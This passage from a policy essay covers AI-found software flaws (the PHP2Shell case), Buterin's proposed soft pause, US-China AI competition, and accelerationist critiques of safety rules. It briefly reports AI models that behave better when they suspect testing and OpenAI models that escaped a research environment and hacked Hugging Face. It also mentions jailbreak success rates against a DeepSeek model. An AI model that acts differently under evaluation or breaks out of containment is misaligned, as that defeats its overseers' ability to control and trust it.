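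The secrecy largely worked. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, found no initial wave of mass hacking, although many servers still lacked the fixes nine days later. He also credits luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Later accounts disagree about the damage. In early November, the headline of Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) used the phrase "ravages servers" to describe the attack. A month later, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

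Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that, according to OpenAI, frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. If so, the margin was narrow, because Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). The software company Chainguard cited reports of attacks to justify releasing fixes before the agreed date. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up and that Chainguard should have waited.

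The dates also suggest that faster discovery helps attackers more than defenders unless repairs speed up too. After the audit began, defenders took 12 days to find an attack and another 71 to release a fix, or 83 in all. If a better AI model had found the attack in one day, the work would still have taken 72 days, only 13% less. An attacker with the same model, who doesn't have to repair anything, would have saved 11 of the 12 days. AI can write repairs, as DARPA's contest showed, but the PHP team's main difficulty was choosing a repair that would not break thousands of other programs.

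Installing the fix takes still more time. Many website owners spent the first day working out whether they used PHP. Two days after the October release, another critical flaw became public, and PHP's users were still waiting for a fix in mid-November (Arghire, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026). PHP then released fixes for seven critical flaws (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026). One of them was needed because an October fix had been incomplete.

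PHP is also a clear case of underfunded protection. Its foundation's director told Reuters in October that it had one full-time staff member. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026), team member Daubois describes a small group of volunteers and contractors and asks businesses for money. AI has added to their work. Between 1 July and the October release, the team disclosed 15 security flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

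AI companies have given more in free tools than in cash. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for software flaws. It offered up to $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Free scanning finds more flaws, but someone still has to pay people to fix them.

### The same tool on both sides

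In the PHP case, the defenders succeeded partly by delaying everyone else, so it doesn't show that defences can replace slowing down. The researchers kept the attack secret for ten weeks while the developers wrote a fix. Secrecy would have given much less protection if criminals had had access to equally good AI models in August. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public for a similar reason. Holding back the dangerous use of a technology until the defence is ready is the other half of Bostrom's advice.

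An AI model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and Nielsen thinks many technologies are like this. Even a shield against nuclear missiles can encourage attack, because a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to strike first. Brain implants might help people keep up with AI, but they might also help governments control their citizens. A vaccine can help an attacker that protects its own soldiers before releasing a disease. Nielsen still counts vaccines as defensive on balance, but he warns donors to reassess such judgments regularly and to ask people with different views.

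A fund for defensive technology needs more than a list of good inventions. Air filters are almost purely defensive, since they are hard to use to harm anyone. A tool that finds software flaws can help attackers or defenders, depending on who gets it first and how quickly they can act on what they find.

### Buterin's soft pause

Buterin found one objection to his 2023 essay especially compelling. According to this objection, defences might work if people had 50 years to build them. But if AI matches humans within about three years and far surpasses them three years later, nobody will have time to install new ventilation and rewrite the world's software, so people will also have to slow down the most dangerous AI. In *d/acc*, Buterin accepts that this situation is possible and asks which restrictions he could support.

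His preferred restriction is legal liability. He would start with the people who use AI, because they decide what it does. He would then add the companies that supply and develop it, because they can pay for more damage. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would encourage companies to secure their computers and perhaps to support projects like PHP, but it would be unfair to owners whose software had a flaw that nobody had yet fixed.

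If liability were not enough, Buterin would support a worldwide "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Manufacturers would put a secure chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, all provided digital signatures every week. The same signatures would authorise every machine, so nobody could exempt a favoured country or army.

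This design fits Buterin's distrust of central power. In a series of online polls, he asked whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolized by a single group. Delay won all nine comparisons. Nielsen replies that Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run money, so their dislike of monopolies isn't surprising.

Still, the soft pause would give three organisations enormous power over the economy. Suppose each had a 1% chance every week of failing to sign when it should, because of a mistake, a hack or a political dispute. The system needs 156 signatures a year, so it would have about a 21% chance (0.99^156) of getting through a year without an accidental shutdown. A grace period or a spare signatory would reduce this risk, but would also make a deliberate pause slower or harder to start. Because existing machines lack the chip, governments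 would have to require it years before they needed it.

A pause on this scale would delay the training of new models, and hospitals and businesses that had come to rely on AI would also lose most of their computing power. Buterin thinks a year of emergency preparation could be worth a hundred years of complacent work, but he doesn't claim that a pause would last. He expects a laptop to be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today in about five years, and calls both liability and the pause stopgaps. They would allow time to secure computers against hacking, prepare for engineered diseases and protect people from manipulation, the three ways he thinks an AI might take over.

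### Dangers with no second chance

Buterin is hopeful about defences partly because, he writes, each generation of technology has often fixed problems caused by the one before when people made the effort. Critics on a forum popular with AI safety researchers reply that smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer did their damage over many years, which left time to respond. If the first failure of a superintelligent AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to fix the problem. Some add that destroying something is usually easier than protecting it, and that an attacker with slightly greater intelligence might gain a decisive advantage in weapons.

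Nielsen has a related worry about what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make once somebody knew how. Nobody has shown that such recipes exist. He finds d/acc very sensible if they don't, but if they do, he thinks the only workable protection is for nobody to learn them, which would require limits on some kinds of research, including research by AI.

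## Would safer AI help the United States compete with China?

Opponents of limits on AI research in the United States usually argue that China would carry on regardless. Some safety advocates answer that safety is itself a competitive advantage. AE Studio lists a Wall Street Journal article, *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, among its publications. Two of its leaders, Rosenblatt and Berg (2025), made a similar case in the same newspaper in December 2025, writing in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?* that whoever solves the technical problems of alignment "builds more capable systems and wins the race".

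Supporters of the argument think Beijing already understands that safer AI would help it compete. They cite Chinese policy, which has called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI since 2017, and an $8.2 billion AI investment fund that China launched in 2025. But the fund is for the AI industry in general, and Chinese companies have published little safety work. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025.

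Even if alignment improves AI models, it would not automatically favour the United States. Chinese companies can read published research, and they train their models with human feedback too. An American breakthrough would help both countries if its discoverers published it. If they kept it secret, Chinese systems would stay more dangerous, and a catastrophe that began in China could still kill Americans. Advocates have offered four reasons why safety would nevertheless help the United States more than China. These concern military trust, theft, foreign sales and computer chips.

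### Military trust

Rosenblatt and Berg complain that the Pentagon is negotiating AI contracts worth up to $200 million each without comparable spending on making the systems steerable. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains why that might matter. Until recently, armed forces made limited use of AI because it wasn't capable enough, but as it improves, a lack of trust will increasingly be what limits its use. A system that can plan an operation is most useful when it has access to command systems, and officers should give it that access only if they are confident about what it will do.

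In 1991 a software timing error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers can trace such an error through the code, but they can't check a neural network in the same way. A misaligned system may also do more harm as it becomes more capable. For example, if it has learned to pick the wrong targets, it will hit more of them.

The argument assumes that armed forces will wait to use a system until they trust it, but the Pentagon has announced that it won't wait. Its January 2026 strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A military that believes it is in a race may use systems it doesn't trust, much as hospitals used a sepsis tool that didn't work.

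The experience of Anthropic, the AI company best known for safety, also counts against the argument. In July 2025 it signed a deal with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. By the following February, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026), officials were threatening to label the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using the models for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon carried out its threat, as Fortune (2026) reported in April, and Anthropic lost its military customer.

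The two sides meant different things by trustworthy AI. Commanders mean AI that obeys. General James "Spider" Marks argued in Fortune in July 2026 that the armed forces need open models, which they can inspect and run themselves, because a private supplier can decide which questions its model will answer. The Pentagon therefore has a reason to pay for research that keeps a model obedient to its operator, but not for a model that refuses orders. Making weapons more obedient also doesn't make anyone else safer if the person giving the orders is reckless.

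A military buyer that wanted proof of alignment would have trouble getting it, because models tend to behave better when they suspect they are being tested. CNAS reports that in some alignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of this suspicion more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the previous version.

Rosenblatt and Berg make a stronger case for public money than for their claim that safer AI would help the United States win. They want defence contracts to reserve computing power for research on reliable shutdown and hidden sabotage, because private labs "optimize for commercial performance" and leave such problems unsolved. That is a good reason for the government to pay, but by giving it they concede that this part of alignment doesn't make companies money.

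### Stolen models

A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards. A successful thief could copy in an afternoon a model that an American company had spent months and a large amount of money building. If the model has a trillion weights of one byte each, it takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second can send in a little over two hours.

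The benefit of better security can be compared with the delay it causes. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States is nine months ahead, a theft would erase the lead, and better security would cut the chance of theft by 40 percentage points. The security would save an average of 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 months of lead, so it would be worth a delay of up to 3.6 months. Few other safety measures help so directly in a competition between countries.

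The threat of theft is credible. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and judged that AI companies could not yet withstand a determined attack by a leading state. Rosenblatt and Berg cite the case of a former Google engineer whom prosecutors charged that year with stealing AI secrets while working for Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026, though the files he took described chips and data centres and didn't include model weights.

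Guarding the weights would protect only part of the American lead. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of large-scale "distillation", which means sending an American model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Distillation doesn't require access to the weights, so the developer has to watch for suspicious customers. A country that did steal the weights would still need enough chips to run the model.

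The argument about theft is the best of the four because people who fear China and people who fear catastrophe both want to prevent it. Good security also keeps dangerous models away from criminals, but it doesn't make a model obey the people guarding it. It also conflicts with releasing weights for anyone to download, which the Trump administration was expected to favour. In *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration*, Brundage warned the incoming government that open release would give adversaries ever more powerful systems and might become "intolerable" to officials who wanted to stay ahead of China.

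### Selling AI abroad

If foreign buyers prefer AI they can trust, safer American models should win customers from Chinese ones. Anthropic cites government tests in which a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

A buyer with no malicious requests gains little from better safeguards, and many buyers care more about price. Brian Chesky, who runs Airbnb, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models because they were good, fast and cheap. In a study that year, researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of open-model downloads over the previous year, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are a poor measure of sales, and Anthropic points out that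 businesses use Chinese open models less than the best closed ones.

Governments care about trust, but mostly about who gets their data. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in early 2025, and Australia banned it from government devices. A company can avoid that problem by downloading the weights and running them on its own computers. Nobody in Washington or San Francisco can then switch the model off. Marks's reason for preferring open models therefore applies even more strongly to a foreign government, but this lack of outside control worries safety researchers.

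China may soon give up this advantage. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects China's most powerful models to stop being free to download. Alibaba has kept the strongest version of its latest model closed, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). If Fedasiuk is right, American companies would compete with Chinese ones on more equal terms.

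Chinese companies are also catching up on safety. Thorbecke cites an analysis that found only 3.6% of 857 model releases from 2021 to September 2026 came with a safety report. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report that includes outside tests for catastrophic risks, DeepSeek has paid outsiders to test whether a model could escape human control, and Moonshot has reduced its latest model's hacking abilities. If this continues, the world will be safer, but American companies will find it harder to sell safety as their speciality.

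### Chips and the American lead

The fourth argument concerns chip exports. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and American companies design most of them. Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a national security official in Trump's first term, called for strong export controls on chips in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025). If the controls keep China behind, American developers can slow down when they need to without losing their lead.

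Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It suggests that tighter controls could give the United States 11 times as much computing power as China's AI companies. Yet it puts the American lead in the models themselves at only "several months", which it blames on smuggled chips, overseas data centres and distillation. It believes that closing these loopholes could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. Anthropic would benefit from such controls because they restrict its competitors.

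Other estimates also suggest a short lead. The research group Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The writer Sebastian Mallaby thinks the two countries are level. *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026), a summary of his New York Times essay, reports that he visited four Chinese cities and found companies renting data centres abroad to get round the controls. He concludes that Washington should cooperate with Beijing on safety, since it can't hold China back. But Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has asked whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the risks that worry American companies. His question implies a real gap, and he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the American lead.

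A lead over China makes AI safer only if someone uses it for safety, and American companies have often used it to compete with one another. Brundage described "cutthroat competition" and corner-cutting when the United States was comfortably ahead. A company that pauses for three months may still be ahead of DeepSeek, but its American rivals will have overtaken it. Using the national lead for safety therefore requires a law or agreement that binds all the leading American companies. Brundage saw another use for the lead, since he thought good export controls would give the United States "breathing room" to be more relaxed about open models.

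### How much care a lead can buy

If American developers slow down while Chinese ones don't, each month of delay shortens the American lead by a month. With a lead of seven months, a three-month delay would leave four months, and a one-year delay would put China five months ahead.

Lifland has modelled some of the proposed delays. One would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build more capable ones. He estimates this would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. A seven-month lead is longer than either delay, though not by much in the second case, and the other comparisons are less favorable.

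| Lead or delay | Length |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's average for the American lead since 2023 | 7 months |
| Lead that Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure | 12–24 months |
| Extra time that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk | 1–2 years |
| Slowdown that Lifland thinks would make the risk very small | Many years |

Even the lead that Anthropic hopes for would be barely long enough for the time Amodei wants, and taking that time would use it up. Lifland wants more time than any forecast lead would provide, so he favours an international agreement. If China refused, he would have American developers go as slowly as they could without losing.

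Three things could make the lead last longer. One is that China's progress partly depends on America's. If a quarter of China's progress came from copying American models, a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well, and a seven-month lead would last a little over nine months (7 ÷ 0.75).

AI could also speed up safety research. If it made this work five times faster, seven months would allow almost three years' worth of research at the old pace. Much of Amodei's optimism about a short slowdown depends on a speedup like this, but Lifland considers the companies' plans for it vague.

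Many safety measures take computing power instead of time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that concrete safety demands would slow progress by perhaps 1–2%. If developers quadruple their computing power every year, a tenfold advantage is worth about 20 months. Giving up 2% of the power then sets them back about five days, and giving up a fifth sets them back about two months. Tests, security and alignment research would therefore use up little of the American lead, so politicians who reject them because of China are mostly mistaken. Competition with China is, however, a serious objection to the United States attempting a long pause alone.

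### Talk of a race

Some critics think advocates should not argue in terms of competition. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it could frighten rivals into speeding up and make time spent on safety seem like falling behind. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, since its policies focused on applying AI across the economy. He thought American companies were using the supposed race to resist regulation.

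Later events fit part of this warning. The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World’s Global Superpowers* argues that the United States should beat China through "diffusion, abundance, and national strength" and opposes adopting Anthropic's "safety regime". Advocates had hoped the same language would win support for safety.

The fear exists on both sides. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", and that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His post spread widely in China, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. American safety advocates who promise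 victory over China give Chinese officials good reason for that suspicion.

Amodei said in 2017 that technology races can make safety catastrophes more likely, in a remark quoted in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*. Anthropic now warns that calling the competition a "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, but in the same paper it describes a "race for global AI leadership" and urges the United States to extend its lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He also asks which capabilities the United States is supposed to lead in, how that lead would turn into military power, and what China would do if it saw an overwhelming American advantage coming.

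The advocates can reply that politicians believed in a race with China before anyone mentioned alignment. Rosenblatt went to Washington just after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and feared that lawmakers would permanently lose interest in alignment if they kept hearing it described as a burden. Someone who refuses to discuss China will probably persuade few of them. It is safer to tell them that tests take days rather than years than to promise that safety will win the race, because the claim about tests is true whether or not there is a race.

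### The Manhattan trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a more fundamental objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that such an advantage would also be a reason not to race, because China would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the American project before it succeeded. The Americans would also be rushing to build the system they were least able to control. If they did control it, whoever was in charge could use it to overpower American democracy.

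They add that each country should prefer mutual restraint to a race if it trusts the other to hold back. Suppose each country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back alone at 0. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above two thirds. If inspectors could catch cheating early enough to raise the value of holding back alone from 0 to 1, the threshold would fall to one half.

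The case for mutual restraint depends on a government preferring it to racing alone. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence might value winning more, in which case racing is better however much it trusts its rival. Amodei is close to this view, because he believes that careful developers can make AI safe and that authoritarian states must not build it first. The disagreement is therefore partly about how hard alignment is. A government should want a deal more if it thinks superintelligence would endanger whoever builds it.

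In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to secure a mutual agreement. Anthropic thinks talks go best when the United States is far ahead. A large lead gives the United States something to bargain with, but it also makes an agreement to freeze both countries' current positions much less attractive to China. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) proposed avoiding this problem by having both governments back a single lab.

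### The talks of 2026

Official talks on AI safety between the United States and China had stopped for two years before 2026, as Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from both governments, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal.

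The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. In a one-line account, China said the countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep it "always under human control". Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without describing any. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. Thorbecke quotes a narrower version, in which Bessent ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how this would work, and that Washington was meanwhile tightening a ban on Chinese companies.

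These modest agreements show that rivalry does not rule out all cooperation. Trump made them while insisting that beating China matters most in AI. They also fit the argument in University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that the United States can gain from working with China on safety without trusting it, sharing its own best models or slowing down. An incident channel could stop either government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack, and it would not weaken either country's position in the race. A joint slowdown would require the United States to give up some of its lead or China to accept being behind, and neither government has offered that yet.

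## Why do accelerationists reject these arguments?

Growth-based arguments for safety appeal to the accelerationists' own goal, but most accelerationists reject them. The best-known statement of their position is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) by Marc Andreessen, who co-founded a venture capital firm that invests heavily in technology companies, including AI developers. He thinks technology is the only lasting source of growth, because rich societies are losing population and natural resources are limited. He wants intelligence and energy to become so cheap that physical goods cost no more than pencils. Because AI could prevent deaths from car crashes and pandemics, he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls those deaths a form of murder.

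Bostrom also counts the deaths that delay would cause, but he weighs them against the deaths from a failed launch, which Andreessen does not do. Andreessen lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names for a campaign against technology. He also attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until there is good evidence that it is safe. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that he would have made a powerful argument about the harm of delay if he had left out his list of enemies.

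Andreessen's list of recommended thinkers begins with two anonymous e/acc accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. The first belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a former Google scientist who founded the hardware company Extropic. In 2022 the two published notes arguing from physics that the universe favours civilisations that capture and use more energy, and that people should help this process. They had no particular allegiance to biological life. Someone who holds that view may not regard the replacement of humans by machines as a catastrophe, so the argument that safety protects human prosperity would do little to persuade them. Andreessen disagrees with the two on this point, insisting that machines work for people.

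Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a more conventional case. His 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a report in the same tradition, accepts that AI can pose real threats and that many critics argue fairly, but accuses others of exaggerating threats to frighten policymakers into extreme measures.

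### Market discipline

Andreessen believes that a company whose customers stay away has to improve or close. On this view, companies will supply safety if customers want it, and a law can only add paperwork. The same reasoning implies that nobody has to advocate for safety that is profitable, and it is a good argument when applied to ordinary reliability.

He also cites a figure that supports a stronger case against regulation than the one he makes. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that companies keep only about 2% of the value their new technologies create. Suppose a safety rule makes a company abandon a product that would have earned it $10 million. At 2%, the product would have been worth $500 million to society as a whole. A regulator that asks companies what the rule would cost them may count only the $10 million.

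But the same figure counts against relying on the market for safety. If companies keep only 2% of the value of the safeguards they invent, they will leave many worthwhile ones uninvented. Market discipline is also weak when the victims aren't customers. Even when the victims were customers, as in fatal plane crashes, the airlines' shares fell only slightly.

MIT Sloan's *What is techno-optimism?* reports a different objection from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that deliberate decisions have always affected who gains from a technology, so it won't benefit everyone automatically. Their objection is mainly about how people share abundance, and an accelerationist could accept it and still oppose safety rules.

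### Rules that outgrow their purpose

A rule that helps growth when it passes may later stop helping. Economists who distrust regulators have long pointed out that an official who approves a harmful product may lose their job, while one who blocks a useful product rarely faces complaints, because people don't know what they have missed. Officials therefore have a reason to keep adding requirements. Berger and Oehlsen concede that this happened with ethics boards and environmental reviews.

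The European Union's privacy law, which took effect in 2018, is an unusually direct test because its drafters justified it in the preamble partly on the grounds that data protection would create the trust the digital economy needed to develop. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the law took effect and the number of new apps fell by half. Better privacy may have been worth this, but the law did not bring the growth in apps that we would expect from the argument about trust.

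Accelerationists' own examples are often weaker. Andreessen writes that people invented the precautionary principle to stop nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, especially on air pollution. American utilities also stopped ordering reactors for several reasons besides regulation. R Street's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which welcomed Vance's 2025 speech in Paris, blames layers of restrictive rules for Europe's failure to produce leading technology companies. But Google and Amazon dominated their markets long before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Europe had stricter data rules than the United States from the 1990s, but it also had less venture capital and many separate national markets.

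Safety advocates can best reply by proposing laws that are hard to broaden. Amodei would let a regulator block a model only for four listed dangers, and Congress could also make such a law expire unless renewed. Advocates can add that without a narrow rule now, an accident may lead to a much broader one. A later Congress could still broaden the law.

### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance behind many American regulations. Baptists wanted states to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable argument, and the bootleggers had money to spend on getting the law passed.

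The model is most useful for predicting what a law will look like. In the late 1970s, the American government effectively required new coal-fired power stations to install equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists supported the requirement. So did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, because it took away the main advantage of cleaner western coal. A limit on pollution alone would have let power stations choose the cheaper method.

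Andreessen applied the model to AI in a June 2023 essay. The Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were heads of AI companies who would profit if rules kept out start-ups and free models. Rules could do this by imposing fixed costs. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $20 million spends 25%. Europe's privacy law seems to have had such an effect. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that the market for website technology, such as advertising and analytics tools, became 17% more concentrated soon after the law took effect, as websites dropped their smaller suppliers.

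### Sacks and Clark

The best-known use of this argument against an AI company came in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published a speech called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). He compared people facing AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and finds, when the light comes on, that they are real creatures and not a pile of clothes. He called himself a true technology optimist who was also "deeply afraid". He made the fairly mild request that the public make AI companies publish data on jobs, users' mental health and misaligned systems.

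David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets rules to serve its interests instead of the public's. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) explains that the two sides were already fighting over state laws. The White House had wanted a ten-year block on these laws. Anthropic called that plan "too blunt" and, after it failed, endorsed a California law, SB 53.

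Amodei answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He noted that the Senate had rejected the ten-year block by 99 votes to 1. He said that SB 53, which made the largest developers publish their safety protocols, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, as Anthropic had helped to propose. Anthropic also sold its models to tens of thousands of start-ups, so it would lose customers if it harmed them.

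The exemption is good evidence against Sacks's charge, because a bootlegger would want a rule that burdened small competitors most. With the exemption, the start-up in the earlier example pays nothing. But the exemption doesn't rule out a weaker version of the charge. A serious competitor would soon outgrow it, since Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. A company also benefits when the law requires its rivals to do what it already does.

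Opponents of regulation have financial interests too. Axios noted that Sacks and other members of the White House team came from wealthy parts of the technology industry, and Andreessen's firm profits when the companies it owns face fewer rules. In the "bootleggers and Baptists" model, libertarians could be the Baptists, who support deregulation on principle, and investors the bootleggers, who profit from it. The model can therefore help explain why a policy wins, but it doesn't show whether the policy is good.

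### Release first, repair later

Thierer's school took much of its theory of safety from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that societies become safer mainly by trying things, noticing what goes wrong and fixing it, so a regulator who forbids every trial that might end in error also prevents people from learning. LeCun's turbojet argument rests on similar reasoning. Andreessen adds the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that people close to a problem know things no central planner can.

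Releasing a product and repairing its faults later works well when errors are small. If a month of testing would postpone $100 million of benefits, and customers would otherwise find the fault after $5 million of damage, it is better to release the product and repair it. But if the fault had a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $200 million, and the testing would be worthwhile if it reliably found the fault. The approach fails if nobody could recover from the first error.

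In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Companies therefore can't prevent every accident by being careful about release. An accelerationist can answer that OpenAI fixed the problem afterwards. It paused parts of its training for two weeks, restricted its models' internet access and monitored their reasoning more closely.

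Repair also takes time. After researchers showed how to attack PHP, its developers took 71 days to release a fix. If a more capable AI model appears every two months and finds new flaws, repairs will fall behind. Anyone who thinks people make technology safe by adapting to it therefore has a reason to worry about how fast AI improves.

### Suspicious motives

Many accelerationists suspect that people who make these arguments talk about growth as a tactic, and would want to slow AI down whatever the effect on growth. They have some evidence. Aguirre told Canadian politicians that safety would increase the use of AI, but the institute he co-founded had organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. AE Studio wrote about clean energy for readers who feared AI and about fighter jets for Washington. Clark told his audience in Berkeley that a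 crisis would give policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which makes it easier to see his mild requests as a first step.

Even some safety advocates think the optimism is expressed out of duty. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei "feels obligated" to begin with AI's great potential and asserts without argument that things can go well.

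An advocate's motives can't make a claim about crash rates or drug approvals false. They matter more when a reader relies on the advocate to choose the evidence. Suppose that 20 studies have tested whether a safety rule helped an industry, and an advocate cites the five most favourable. The advocate could produce a similar list whether five studies or 15 were favourable, so the reader has to look for the other studies. Motives also help predict what somebody will ask for next. A legislator who agrees to a cheap test has good reason to wonder whether its supporters will later demand a pause.

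This suspicion is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's. He accuses Anthropic of talking about danger to make money, while other accelerationists accuse safety advocates of being motivated by fear when they talk about money. Different people in the same alliance could have these different motives, as Yandle's model allows, but they can't easily both be one person's main motive. For Clark and Amodei, fear seems more likely. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), the journalist Reed Albergotti concludes that they "aren't faking it". He quotes Liron Shapira, a critic who thinks Anthropic makes it respectable for anybody to build dangerous AI but accepts that its employees are genuinely worried.

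In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for an open letter about deliberately pacing automated AI research, which seemed to confirm the suspicion. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, from the pro-innovation think tank Institute for Progress, takes the letter to imply that companies are close to automating their own research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that someone should build a way to slow it down.

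The accusation fits some advocates much better than others. People who had always wanted a slowdown would have supported the letter, but so would people who changed their minds as AI began to do more of the research. Their earlier positions help to tell them apart. Aguirre's institute wanted a pause in 2023, when AI models could do far less. Amodei thought at the time that even binding rules were premature, and in November 2026 he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland disagrees and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible.

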